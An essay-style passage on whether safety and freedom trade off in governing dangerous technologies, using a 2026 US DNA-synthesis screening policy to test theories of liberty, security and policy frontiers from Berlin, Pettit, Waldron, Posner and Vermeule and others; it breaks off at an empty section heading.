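# Whether safety and freedom trade off in governing powerful technologies

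## What do "safety" and "freedom" mean when a technology is governed?

Governments and firms restrict many technologies that can do great harm, including explosives, nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Such control consists of legal or technical limits on who may develop, hold or use a technology, and the monitoring that enforces those limits. It is usually meant to provide safety, a low probability of serious harm to people from accidents, misuse or attack. It also usually reduces freedom, people's ability to act without interference by others or the state. Philosophers, lawyers and economists disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people who argue over a "trade-off" often mean different things by "safety" and "freedom".

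### A restriction on DNA machines

A benchtop DNA synthesizer builds strands of DNA in whatever order its user types in. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the machine is small enough for a laboratory or kitchen counter. Its owner can print sequences on the spot instead of ordering them from a company that might check the order. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that covers these machines. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, sets out the terms. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen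 every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, apart from some limited offline use. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

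The people who gain safety are those whom an engineered pathogen might infect, most of whom will never see a synthesizer. Each gains a little, though nobody knows quite how much. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper report relaying coverage by *Science* magazine, two biosecurity researchers welcome the policy or its aim but doubt its reach. Kevin Esvelt of MIT observes that an attacker could spread purchases of shorter pieces over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many machines already in use, which the policy does not cover, and about ways of altering DNA without building it from scratch.

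Federal grantees lose some freedom under the policy. They can no longer buy from any manufacturer they like, must prove who they are, and use machines that may reject their requests. NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023) lists pharmaceuticals, agricultural products and advanced fuels among the work that depends on DNA synthesis, so the restrictions could affect people other than biologists. Because the policy is enforced through federal funding, privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals lose nothing directly, and a hobbyist with a machine at home may be freer than a university virologist.

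### Three senses of freedom

How much freedom the virologist has lost depends on what freedom is. Isaiah Berlin's lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" gives the best-known account of freedom as non-interference, which he called negative liberty. On this account, a person is free to the extent that nobody obstructs what she could otherwise do, so the virologist loses some freedom whenever the machine blocks a job, however good the reason.

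Even this simple measure is hard to apply. The American policy is a condition on grants, which a scientist can escape only by giving up her funding, and it is debatable whether such a condition counts as interference. British law is a clearer case. According to the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, nobody may possess certain listed animal pathogens, or DNA that could produce them, without a licence. A full count must also include the interference that a restriction prevents. Someone who deliberately infects a stranger interferes with that stranger about as gravely as one person can, so a refusal at the machine could prevent more interference than it imposes.

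Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. Someone is dominated when another person has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who may go for years without interference and is still not free. Interference can also occur without domination, as when a just law restricts citizens who are able to contest it. For Pettit, then, whether someone is refused matters less than who has the power to refuse and who can hold them to account.

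The DNA rule could have the machine refuse only sequences on a public list, with an independent body to hear appeals. Another version could let the seller decide whether each customer has a good enough reason to buy. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act resembles the second version. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that sellers of listed "biotechnology products of concern" would have to assess each customer's "legitimate need" and refuse suspicious transactions. A seller who approved every order would interfere with nobody, but customers would still be subject to the seller's judgement. Whether that amounts to domination depends on what a refused customer can do about the refusal.

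Safety can conflict with freedom here. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. This means enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Keeping gaps in the screening secret does not harm an honest customer, but if the reasons for refusing an order were also secret, she would have nothing to contest. On the other hand, a private person who could make a pandemic pathogen, with nobody in a position to stop him, would hold unchecked power over everyone it could reach. A rule that checks him adds to freedom in Pettit's sense, provided that somebody also checks the people who administer the rule.

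Autonomy is the capacity to form aims of one's own and direct one's life by them. It requires real options and some ability to plan, as well as freedom from interference. Two restrictions that each obstruct a single order can therefore affect autonomy very differently. Screening that delays a routine order by a day hardly affects anyone's autonomy, but a refusal that ends a virologist's work on the one pathogen she has studied for twenty years greatly affects hers. Safety may also support autonomy, because people who live in fear of an outbreak cannot plan well. Berlin distrusted the related idea of positive liberty, or self-mastery, because rulers can claim to know people's real aims better than the people themselves do and coerce them in the name of freedom. His warning applies to any regulator who tells researchers that a restriction makes them freer.

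### Freedom in general and particular liberties

People usually lose the liberty to do some particular thing rather than freedom as such. In *Safety and Security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2012) distinguishes liberty as a general category from the particular liberties that we may regard as basic. The American DNA policy limits research, because some experiments now need a screener's approval, and trade, because uncertified firms cannot sell to grantees. It also reduces customers' privacy through identity checks, long-lived records and reports that can reach the FBI. It does not restrict speech, because it applies to making a sequence and not to writing about one.

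There is no common unit for adding up liberties, and the total depends on which ones someone thinks to include. In the text that the Council of the EU circulated, the European Commission's Biotech Act proposal has a paragraph on fundamental rights that names the freedom to conduct a business, access to health care and the protection of the environment. The paragraph does not mention privacy or the freedom of scientific research, although the Act would require sellers to record every transaction in the products of concern. A claim that a measure barely restricts freedom may be true only of the liberties that the person making it considered.

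### What safety leaves out of security

Waldron writes mainly about security, which is supposedly balanced against liberty. He complains that political theorists analyze liberty carefully but almost never ask what security means. The simplest answer is what he calls the pure safety conception, on which people become more secure as their probability of being killed or injured falls. Waldron thinks this conception is indispensable but leaves too much out.

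Waldron asks the reader to imagine people who survive an enemy's attacks by cowering in sealed rooms. They are safe, but few would call them secure. The same is true of people who keep their daily routines but have to give up careers, education or raising a family. They want to protect a mode of life, which for Waldron includes their reasonable hopes for its future.

Security also involves assurance. Someone who survives a year of terror unharmed was safe, as it turned out, but she could not make use of that safety because she did not know of it in advance. Waldron takes this point from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that expectation joins the separate moments of a life into a whole. Bentham applied the idea to property, arguing that people who fear losing what they have cannot enjoy it even while they have it.

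Waldron counts freedom from fear as part of security in its own right, though he admits that fear does not follow the actual risk. He supposes that many Americans in 2006 feared terrorism as much as if attacks were as frequent as in Israel. Refusing to calm them with the measures Israel would need seems condescending, but adopting those measures could injure other people without making anyone safer, and at the extreme could mean locking up innocent young Muslim men. Waldron will not drop fear from the concept just to avoid this difficulty. For technology, the case for dropping it seems stronger than he allows, because a government that counts reassurance as security can produce some through publicity alone, and the public may fear a new machine for reasons that have little to do with what it can do.

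His remark about institutions is easier to apply. Search warrants, early hearings and legal representation are ways of dealing with danger, and they are also part of the life people want to keep. A government that suspends them to fight a threat disrupts some of what it set out to protect.

Waldron's analysis gives a mixed result for the DNA policy. The policy probably improves safety by making an engineered outbreak somewhat less likely, and it leaves most people's daily lives as they were. It offers less assurance, because nobody can be very confident that the screening will still work in 2035. NTI notes that a future administration can revise the policy, and that the duties of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that will test the screening programs, are "subject to the availability of funding".

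Waldron keeps physical survival at the core of security, which he treats as a complex function of individual people's safety. Some people can therefore be more secure than others, and his objections to the image of a balance between safety and freedom start from there.

### Pareto improvements, frontiers and externalities

In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The term can also be applied to two goods, such as safety and freedom, where it means a gain in one with no loss of the other. A change can meet the second definition without meeting the first. Suppose two screening programs catch the same dangerous orders, but the older one also stops one in ten harmless orders, while the newer one stops only one in a hundred. Switching to the newer program gives researchers more freedom without reducing safety, so it is a Pareto improvement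 in the second sense. It is not one in the first sense, because the firm that sells the older program loses its business.

The frontier is the set of feasible policies from which neither safety nor freedom can be increased without reducing the other. A country that still uses the older program is inside its frontier, because a policy better on both counts is available. Monrad and colleagues seem to assume that DNA screening can also be improved on both counts. By 2030 they want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while access stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers. The frontier can move, since a new invention or a more competent agency can change which policies are feasible.

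An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. A laboratory that buys an unscreened synthesizer pays for the machine, while strangers bear most of the risk that someone misuses it. A supplier that screens pays for the screening, while most of the benefit goes to the public. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. Externalities like these are a standard reason for the state to step in. But if quick access to DNA speeds up a vaccine, patients who never heard of the laboratory also gain, and a rule that slows the laboratory harms them. The existence of externalities does not by itself show how strict a rule should be.

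### Three claims about conflict

The claim that safety and freedom trade off can mean three things. It can mean that the two conflict by definition, so that more of one is less of the other. It can mean that they conflict in practice, given existing technologies and institutions. Or it can be a moral claim, that it is right to give up some of one for more of the other. Denials are just as ambiguous. In *Against A Crude Balance*, a Brookings Institution paper on liberty and security, Wittes quotes President Obama's promise to "reject as false the choice between our safety and our ideals" and remarks that the image of a balance survives even in attempts to reject it. Obama's sentence could deny any of the three claims, and different evidence would bear on each.

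The claim that safety and freedom conflict by definition seems plausible mainly if we equate safety with control. Control does reduce people's freedom from interference, more or less by definition. But safety is a low probability of harm, and control is not the only way to achieve it. Gronvall, for example, wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness. Taxpayers would have to fund that, but nobody would lose the liberty to own a machine.

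Waldron calls it too hasty to dismiss the conflict by defining security to include the secure enjoyment of one's liberties. Even if that definition seems to imply that a government could never increase security by cutting liberties, anyone who believes in a trade-off can restate it as one between assurance of liberty and assurance of safety. A related argument gives security priority because rights are worth nothing without it. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) examines this argument at length and replies that a necessary condition need not come first in everything. If people value security for the sake of their rights, it would be perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to those rights.

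Whether safety and freedom conflict in practice is an empirical question, and the answer can change within a few years. For DNA synthesis screening, it depends on how many dangerous orders the screening catches, how many legitimate customers it delays, and what else the same effort could have achieved. The *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published in the trade publication GEN in June 2026, asks American legislators to make screening compulsory and also credits online DNA ordering with speeding up work on vaccines. These positions are easy to reconcile if screening slows that work only slightly, but the signatories have a harder choice to defend if it slows the work a lot.

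The moral claim needs premises that such measurements can't supply. One person may think that the state should not monitor thousands of honest biologists to slightly reduce everyone else's risk, or should at least compensate them if it does. Another may think that biologists never had a right to a machine that endangers strangers. They could agree on every figure about screening and still disagree about the rule. Even someone willing to give up freedom for safety has no reason to do so while a country is inside its frontier, because it could become safer without losing any freedom.

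## Is there a frontier on which more safety must cost freedom?

The best-known argument for such a frontier comes from two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule. *Terror in the Balance* (2007) defends the wide powers that the American government took after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It relies on what they call the tradeoff thesis, that there is such a frontier between security (roughly, safety from terrorism) and liberty.

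### The tradeoff thesis

In *The Social Cost Frontier*, Blackman (2011) describes a diagram of the tradeoff thesis, with liberty on the horizontal axis, security on the vertical axis, and a frontier curve that slopes downward from left to right. A government below the curve can gain either good without losing any of the other. The point it should choose on the curve depends on how much people value each good, so two countries with the same curve could reasonably choose different points.

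Posner and Vermeule's view is milder than the word "tradeoff" suggests. They accept that security and liberty can support each other, and that some policies involve no exchange between them. But they make a much bolder claim in the extracts that make up most of *Online Symposium*, a discussion of their book on the law blog Opinio Juris. They write that a "rational and well-functioning" government will already be on the frontier when an emergency strikes, and will adjust its policies as the frontier shifts. They argue that judges should almost always defer to the government because they know less about threats than it does.

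By "rational and well-functioning", Posner and Vermeule mean a government that makes no systematic reasoning errors, aims at the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to restrict it. Such a government would end up near the frontier almost automatically. A contributor to the same symposium objects in *Is the Empirical Irrelevant?* (Opinio Juris, 2007) that someone has to show that real governments meet these conditions, and doubts that the Bush administration did. Posner and Vermeule do answer one form of this worry, the "ratchet theory" that emergency powers outlast emergencies, by denying that history supports it.

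Some evidence suggests that the United States was inside its frontier in 2001. Opinio Juris' *Some Initial Thoughts on Posner and Vermeule* (2007) quotes Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, as saying that officials had failed and that the attacks "could have and should have been prevented". If he was right, the country could have been safer with the powers its government already had. In a comment on the post, a reader named Matthew Gross replies that almost any disaster in history could have been prevented if no one had made mistakes. His warning is fair, because a policy that only flawless officials could carry out is not feasible and does not belong in the diagram. But we should also estimate the benefits of new powers on the assumption that equally fallible people will use them.

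### How little the thesis establishes

Every finite list of policies has a frontier. If we choose the safest policy on the list, breaking any tie by choosing the freest, then no other policy is safer, and any that is freer must be less safe. The chosen policy is therefore undominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on both safety and freedom and better on at least one. An infinite list needs a mild technical condition to rule out an endless series of ever slightly better policies. The argument uses no facts about terrorism, technology or government, so we can learn little about them from it.

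The thesis leaves open whether a country's actual policy is undominated and how long the frontier is. The safest undominated policy might be almost as free as the freest one, in which case even a society that cared only about safety would give up very little freedom. If one policy is best on both counts, the frontier is a single point and there is no trade-off. The thesis is then vacuously true, because a government at that point cannot increase either good, even by giving up some of the other.

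The thesis also doesn't imply that safety and freedom conflict away from the frontier. A government inside the frontier may still give up freedom for safety, out of haste or ignorance, when it could have had the same safety without losing any freedom. So the fact that a government traded one for the other doesn't prove that it had to. Vermeule (2016), in *Trading liberty for security*, judged that American policy since 2001 had given up some liberty for greater gains in security, while granting that not every change was optimal. Both claims could be true even if other policies would have brought the same gains with half the loss of liberty.

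### Vermeule's reply to his critics

Vermeule's later defence of the thesis, *Security and Liberty* (2014), divides many of his critics into two groups. Some treat liberty as part of what security means, or security as part of what liberty means. Others point out that many policies are not at the frontier. He answers that both points are consistent with the thesis, and that nobody has offered an alternative framework that is both well specified and really different.

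Vermeule is right about the redefinitions, as his own essay *A New Deal for Civil Liberties* (2007) shows. He starts from President Franklin Roosevelt's idea that security is part of liberty, because people need "freedom from fear". He combines it with the philosopher John Dewey's view that liberty is effective power to do specific things, and that any arrangement which gives some people such power restrains others. On this view, a government that detains or watches suspects takes liberty from a few people and gives the many a different liberty, freedom from the fear of attack. Vermeule calls such cases "liberty-liberty tradeoffs".

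The same redescription would work for the American rules on DNA synthesis. The virologist loses the liberty to print whatever DNA she likes, and strangers gain freedom from the fear of an engineered outbreak. But the rules still stop her experiment, so the redescription only relabels the conflict, as Waldron concluded about attempts to define it away. Calling both sides liberty also lets officials present any restriction as a liberation, as Berlin feared. Vermeule himself concludes that civil liberties have no special status and must be justified by their contribution to welfare like anything else, a conclusion that many people reject on moral grounds.

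Vermeule's answer to the other group is also correct, but he concedes most of what they wanted. The claim that a particular country can have more of both safety and freedom is about policy, and his reply doesn't refute it. Wittes, who dislikes the image of a balance, describes the relationship as "hostile symbiosis", in which each depends on the other and also threatens it. The diagram is consistent with this too, since the two can rise together below the curve and conflict on it. Vermeule says that everyone should accept his thesis. They should accept it in this limited form, but it then gives judges no reason to defer to anybody.

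The frontier is also hard to use. Now Without Hesitation's *On trading off security and liberty* (2011), a blog post on a draft of Vermeule's reply, objects that the real curve may not be smooth. At some point, such as the start of warrantless surveillance, a small gain in security might require a large loss of liberty. The post adds that new measures may themselves move the frontier, and that we may never know whether we are on it. Vermeule can accept the point about smoothness, since he says that the curve's shape changes with threats and resources. The point about knowledge is more serious, especially for those who say that people *must* give up freedom to be safer. They have to show that a policy is on the frontier, which means ruling out every alternative, including those that nobody has thought of. Showing that a policy is inside the frontier requires only one feasible alternative that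 is better on one count and no worse on the other.

### The institutional possibility frontier

Four years before *Terror in the Balance*, *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) drew a similar curve for institutions in general. It begins with two dangers. Disorder is the risk that private people will take someone's life or property through murder, theft, fraud, negligence or monopoly pricing. Dictatorship is the corresponding risk from the state and its agents, and includes private use of state power, as when an established firm gets a regulator to keep out its competitors. Corruption counts as disorder when someone bribes an official to escape a deserved penalty, and as dictatorship when the bribe is to get around a rule that officials invented in order to collect bribes.

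The institutional possibility frontier plots the social losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and those from disorder on the vertical axis. Djankov and colleagues measure both against an imaginary world of perfect property rights. Because the axes show losses, the ideal is at the bottom left, whereas in Posner and Vermeule's diagram it is at the top right. Each point represents an institution as it is actually enforced. The point for an antitrust agency, for example, includes the losses from monopolists who evade it and from bribes its inspectors demand from innocent firms.

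These axes sort losses by who causes them, so they don't quite match safety and freedom. A killing by the police counts as dictatorship even though the victim lost safety, and when a monopolist shuts out a rival, the rival's lost freedom counts as disorder. The horizontal axis also measures the harm that state power does rather than the amount of control, so a strict licensing rule that officials apply fairly might score quite low on it, even though it stops many people from doing what they want. That makes the axis closer to Pettit's worry about unchecked power than to Berlin's negative liberty.

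Djankov and colleagues assume that the frontier is convex to the origin, meaning that it bows towards the bottom left corner. When the state is weak, a little more power removes a lot of disorder, and each further increase removes less. The losses from dictatorship and disorder are in the same unit, so they can be added. If *d* is the loss from dictatorship and *f*(*d*) is the least disorder a society can have at that level, the efficient institution minimizes *d* + *f*(*d*). On the graph, points with the same total lie on a line that slopes downward at 45 degrees, and the efficient institution is where the frontier touches the lowest such line it reaches. The slope of *f* there is −1, so one more unit of dictatorship would remove exactly one unit of disorder. More state power reduces the total loss up to that point and increases it beyond.

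The economists place four strategies for controlling business along the frontier, in order of increasing state power. Their example is a country that wants companies to tell the truth when they sell shares.

- Under market discipline, companies are honest because they will want to raise money again. No official can abuse his position, but a fraudster who plans to sell once and disappear has nothing to fear.
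- Under private litigation, cheated investors sue. Judges have little stake in most such disputes, but rich defendants can hire better lawyers, cause delays or bribe the court.
- Under regulation, an agency decides what companies must disclose, inspects their books and punishes offenders. Its staff can become experts and act before the harm occurs, but they can also persecute firms or serve the industry they oversee.
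- Under state ownership, the government takes over the inspection and sale of shares itself. The economists think that public control on this scale can make sense for prisons, the police and the army.

Countries can combine the strategies, for instance by writing disclosure rules and letting investors enforce them in court. The general advice is to use a stronger strategy only where the weaker ones leave too much disorder.

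The frontier's distance from the origin depends on what Djankov and colleagues call civic capital, a society's capacity to get its members to cooperate. They suggest that Sweden could do tolerably well under either laissez-faire or socialism, while property in Albania would be insecure even if the country struck a perfect balance. They say civic capital depends on factors including culture, ethnic division, education and past habits of cooperation. The frontier also differs between activities. Diamond traders, who deal with each other repeatedly, can keep order with almost no help from the state, but sellers of shares to the public cannot. A government can build civic capital over time, but for most reforms it has to take the frontier's position as given.

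The economists admit that civic capital is a somewhat vague concept. It could become just a name for whatever makes some countries do better than others. Still, distinguishing the frontier's position from a country's place on it prevents a common mistake. Swedes are both safer and freer than Albanians, but this does not show that Sweden faces no trade-off, or that Albania could get Swedish results by copying Swedish law, because each country may be on its own frontier.

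### A worked example

Suppose a country has to decide how to govern DNA synthesizers, and every loss can be measured in one unit. The numbers below are made up. Under liability, anyone injured by a synthesizer's products can sue its maker or owner.

| Strategy | Dictatorship losses | Disorder losses | Total | Total if disorder losses triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 2 | 20 | 22 | 62 |
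| Liability suits | 5 | 12 | 17 | 41 |
| Licensing | 10 | 8 | 18 | 34 |
| State ownership | 22 | 6 | 28 | 40 |
| Badly run licensing | 12 | 14 | 26 | 54 |

The first four strategies are all undominated, since each step towards more state power reduces disorder. But each step is less worthwhile than the last. Moving from market discipline to liability adds 3 units of dictatorship and removes 8 of disorder. Moving on to licensing adds 5 and removes 4, and state ownership adds another 12 and removes 2. The country should stop at liability, which has the lowest combined total of dictatorship and disorder, 17.

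Now suppose a new generation of machines can print much longer strands, and this triples the disorder losses under every strategy. Moving from liability to licensing still adds 5 units of dictatorship but now removes 12 of disorder, so licensing has the lowest total, 34. Moving from licensing to state ownership would still raise the total, because it adds 12 units of dictatorship and removes only 6 of disorder. State ownership would have the lowest total only if the disorder losses were more than six times the original figures, whereas licensing overtakes liability once they exceed the original figures by a quarter. Two analysts could easily differ by that much about a new technology, and they would then recommend different laws even if they agreed about the value of freedom.

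After the change the country has 10 units of dictatorship and 24 of disorder, up from 5 and 12. It is worse off on both counts, even though it chose correctly both times. Someone comparing the two periods might conclude that licensing had failed. Djankov and colleagues make the same point about the United States around 1900. Railways and giant firms had injured workers and passengers and overwhelmed the courts, which moved the frontier outwards and twisted it, so that a little regulation now removed more disorder than before. They say that disorder may well have been higher after the reforms than in the mid-nineteenth century, but that this alone does not show the reforms were ineffective. The right comparison is with what would have happened under the old rules and the new dangers, which nobody can observe directly.

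The badly run licensing scheme, whose officials perhaps sell licences to careless buyers and hold up careful ones, is worse than liability on both counts. It has 12 units of dictatorship instead of 5, and 14 of disorder instead of 12, so a country that replaces it with liability reduces both. This stays true when disorder triples, because 42 is still more than 36. Defenders of licensing would then be right that a well-run scheme is the best choice, but the country would still be better off with liability than with the scheme it has.

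### Controls that make both losses worse

In the journal version of their article, Djankov and colleagues give price controls as an example of a policy that increases both dictatorship and disorder. Price controls increase dictatorship because officials set prices selectively and for political reasons, and they increase disorder because they lead to queues and bribery. Djankov and colleagues use the example to show that the frontier need not be convex. By their own definition, though, such a policy isn't on the frontier, since a country could reduce both losses by dropping it. More control therefore doesn't always bring more order, and a government that adds controls may be moving along the frontier or away from it.

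Non-convexity is a separate problem. Suppose the country could also choose a compromise between liability and licensing, with losses of 8 and 11. No other strategy in the table beats it on both counts, so it is undominated. But its total loss is 19, higher than that of either liability or licensing, and it never has the lowest total however much the disorder losses grow or shrink. This is what the economists mean by saying that efficient institutions never lie in a non-convex region.

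Djankov and colleagues also cite evidence that many countries are inside their frontiers. Where governments regulate the entry of new firms more heavily, unofficial economies are larger and product quality is no better by any available measure. These are correlations, and poverty could cause some of both, but they think that poor countries in particular could cut such rules with little increase in disorder. They explain this partly by colonial history, since colonial powers exported legal systems to places with much less civic capital, and partly by politics. If rulers choose institutions to stay in power and enrich themselves, there is no reason to expect the result to be on the frontier. Djankov and colleagues don't think this always happens, and they list opposing pressures, including democratic voting and bargains such as Magna Carta. Still, they trust government much less than Posner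 and Vermeule's argument requires.

Removing limits on officials can also leave a country inside its frontier. Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, recalls two nurses who were about to give his unconscious daughter a transfusion. They read her blood type aloud from the bag and from her chart, then swapped and did it again. They followed the rule because the situation was urgent and a mistake could have killed her. Holmes argues that legal limits on a government can likewise catch errors that officials make under pressure. He acknowledges that transfusions are much more alike than terrorist attacks, and some rules would certainly get in the way. But a licensing office that had to give reasons for each refusal might turn away fewer honest researchers and notice more of its own mistakes.

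### Putting liberty on an axis

Drawing any of these diagrams requires expressing liberty as a single quantity. Blackman reports that Posner and Vermeule find individual liberty "more difficult to determine" and so "basically have to ignore it". Particular liberties have no common unit, so putting them on one axis requires an index, which is a rule for weighting them and adding them up. Djankov and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all losses are in the same unit.

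The choice of index can determine which policies are on the frontier, as well as which point on it is best. Suppose that one DNA policy requires every buyer to register and keeps the records for years, which reduces privacy by 6 units and freedom to trade by 1. Another bans private sales of the machines, which reduces privacy by 1 unit and freedom to trade by 4, and is slightly safer. If the two liberties count equally, registration reduces freedom by 7 units in total and the ban reduces it by 5. The ban is then both safer and freer, so registration is inside the frontier. If freedom to trade counts double, the same effects add up to 8 for registration and 9 for the ban. Registration is then freer and the ban is safer, so choosing between them means giving up some safety or some freedom.

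When two people disagree about whether a country faces a trade-off, they may be weighting liberties differently without saying so. There is no need to weigh liberties against each other when one policy is better for safety and at least as good for every liberty. The newer screening program, which catches the same dangerous orders and stops fewer harmless ones, comes close to this if it collects no more information about customers than the old one. If it collects more, whether it is an improvement depends on how much their privacy is worth.

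## Whose freedom is given up, and for whose safety?

A frontier adds up everyone's safety and everyone's freedom, so two policies can be at the same point on it even though different people give up freedom under each. Waldron raises this problem in "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), which he wrote after the attacks of September 2001, when many people thought the United States had to strike a new balance between liberty and security. He also worried that rights might not be the kind of thing anyone should weigh, that the new restrictions might not reduce the danger, and that the officials who gained power from them might become a danger themselves.

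### What "striking a new balance" means

Waldron first explains the argument he doubts. He measures a person's risk by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its probability. Any amount of liberty brings some risk because some people will misuse it, so a society allows as much liberty as it can without exceeding the risk it is willing to bear. If it then learns that this much liberty is riskier than it thought, and it still won't bear more risk than before, it has to accept less liberty.

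Suppose a country lets anyone own a DNA synthesizer because it believes this adds only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an engineered outbreak each year. It would not have accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance. If biologists then find that the chance is 1 in 1,000, the country seems to have to restrict ownership to be consistent.

Waldron points out that the same discovery could lead to the opposite conclusion. A country might instead set a fixed minimum of liberty, and the discovery would then be a reason for more courage. He suspects that most societies do some of each. A defender of balancing can reply that neither limit should be fixed, and that we should compare the risk a restriction removes with the liberty it takes away. That version is better, but under it a greater danger justifies a restriction only if the restriction would reduce that danger. If attackers can easily get their machines abroad, banning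 private ownership at home will achieve little, however large the risk has become.

### When a minority pays

Waldron writes that when liberty is given up for security, most citizens keep their liberties, while some make a slight sacrifice, others a considerable one, and a few lose their liberty altogether. He calls the usual talk of giving up "our" liberty for "our" security childish. He suggests looking at how liberty and security are each distributed between groups, and then at how a measure would change both distributions.

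In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, terrorists kill 200 people a year at random. The government lets the police raid homes and detain anyone they suspect of making biological weapons, and this halves the deaths from attacks. But the police use these powers only against an ethnic minority.

| Per year | Majority (9 million) | Minority (1 million) | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from attacks, before | 180 | 20 | 200 |
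| Deaths from attacks, after | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent people killed in raids, after | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| All these deaths, after | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| Innocent people in detention, after | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Nobody in this country gives up freedom in return for safety. The majority's risk of death halves, and they lose no liberty. The minority's risk rises from 20 to 35 in a million, and one in every thousand of them is in detention, so they lose both safety and freedom. This looks like an ordinary trade-off only in the national totals, which are 75 fewer deaths and one innocent person in 10,000 in detention.

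Economists often describe security as a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Waldron thinks this is true of belonging to a nation that its enemies do not attack, but not of each individual's safety. Some people are more exposed to a threat, such as poor Israelis who have to travel by bus, and people who resemble the suspects may be in danger from the police. Even the majority may lose something. Someone who sees what officials do to others for her sake may fear that they will one day do the same to her for someone else's. If she is confident that they won't because she is white, her security now depends on her race rather than her citizenship, which Waldron also counts as a loss.

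The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a similar conclusion. Neocleous (2007) notes in *Security, Liberty and the Myth of Balance* that Dworkin found the idea of balance unhelpful because the shifts "we" make in it hardly affect "us", and that he thought the real issue was justice. Oren Gross, a law professor, gives a psychological reason to expect measures that burden some groups more than others. He argues in *Boston Review* that people in a crisis divide the world into "us" and "them" and direct their fear and anger at groups they see as different.

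Defenders of balancing can answer that doing nothing also distributes harm, since another 75 people would die each year without the new powers. A careful balancer could give extra weight to the minority's losses or compensate for them. *Who Holds the Balance?* (Sagar, 2009) describes proposals of this kind from two other law professors. Bruce Ackerman would compensate innocent people caught up in emergency measures, and Cass Sunstein would have courts be especially sceptical of restrictions on particular groups. These are sensible repairs, although no payment compensates the 25 people who died in raids. Anyone who applies them also concedes Waldron's point, because they must first ask who loses.

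The American rules on DNA synthesis also burden a minority, but the burden is much less troubling. Biologists lose mostly time and some privacy, and they gain the same protection from an outbreak as everyone else. The rules would become more troubling if suppliers, when verifying their customers, began to treat a foreign name as a reason to refuse an order.

### Restrictions that mainly reassure

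Waldron complains that people who call for a new balance often have no idea how much it would reduce the threat, and that they may want reprisal or the comfort of seeing the government do something. Wittes quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thought only two or three things had improved airline security since 2001: reinforced cockpit doors, passengers who know they must fight back, and perhaps air marshals. Schneier dismissed the measures that reduce privacy as theatre.

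Waldron counts freedom from fear as part of security, so he has to allow that even a restriction that prevents no harm provides some security if it calms people. He can still object that the calm depends on a false belief.

A defender of balancing should welcome the demand for evidence, because a restriction that reduces no risk gives up freedom without any gain in safety. The harder problem is that outsiders often cannot check whether a restriction reduces risk. Sagar imagines a government that orders a curfew because a neighbour is planning to invade, but refuses to publish its intelligence in case the neighbour learns how it was obtained. Citizens may disagree about the curfew, but only the government has the facts, and it decides which ones to release.

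### Side constraints and trumps

The objections so far are compatible with weighing being the right method, if people do it fairly. Waldron's remaining worry is that civil liberties are associated with rights, and that many theories of rights forbid this sort of weighing.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, held that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not themselves part of the goal. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims at the smallest total of rights violations. If the police could prevent five murders by framing an innocent man, they should do so if the aim is to minimize violations, but not if rights are side constraints. Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. A person may accept pain at the dentist for her own later benefit, but when officials sacrifice one person for others, only those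 others benefit, because there is no larger being called society that gains.

Dworkin described rights as trumps. If someone has a right to do something, the government needs more than a gain in general welfare to justify stopping her. In *Liberty or Security?*, a blog post about American surveillance programs, the philosopher Van der Vossen applies a similar idea to the trade-off. He argues that even if a government could increase security by restricting liberty, it may not be morally permitted to do so, because rights protect most of the freedoms at stake.

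None of this settles which freedoms have that protection. Nobody has a right to endanger strangers without limit, and it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to a DNA synthesizer. Nozick himself thought people could prohibit an activity that merely risks harming others, as long as they compensated those disadvantaged by the prohibition. Similarly, van der Vossen argues that security comes in degrees, so anyone who claims a right to it has to specify how much security that right covers.

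Defenders of balancing can therefore argue that we have to weigh freedom against safety to decide where a right ends. I think they are correct, but a right can still make a difference once its limits are set. If officials may not change those limits whenever the estimated risks change, a researcher can rely on her rights in a way that she couldn't rely on the latest estimate.

### When the harm is very large

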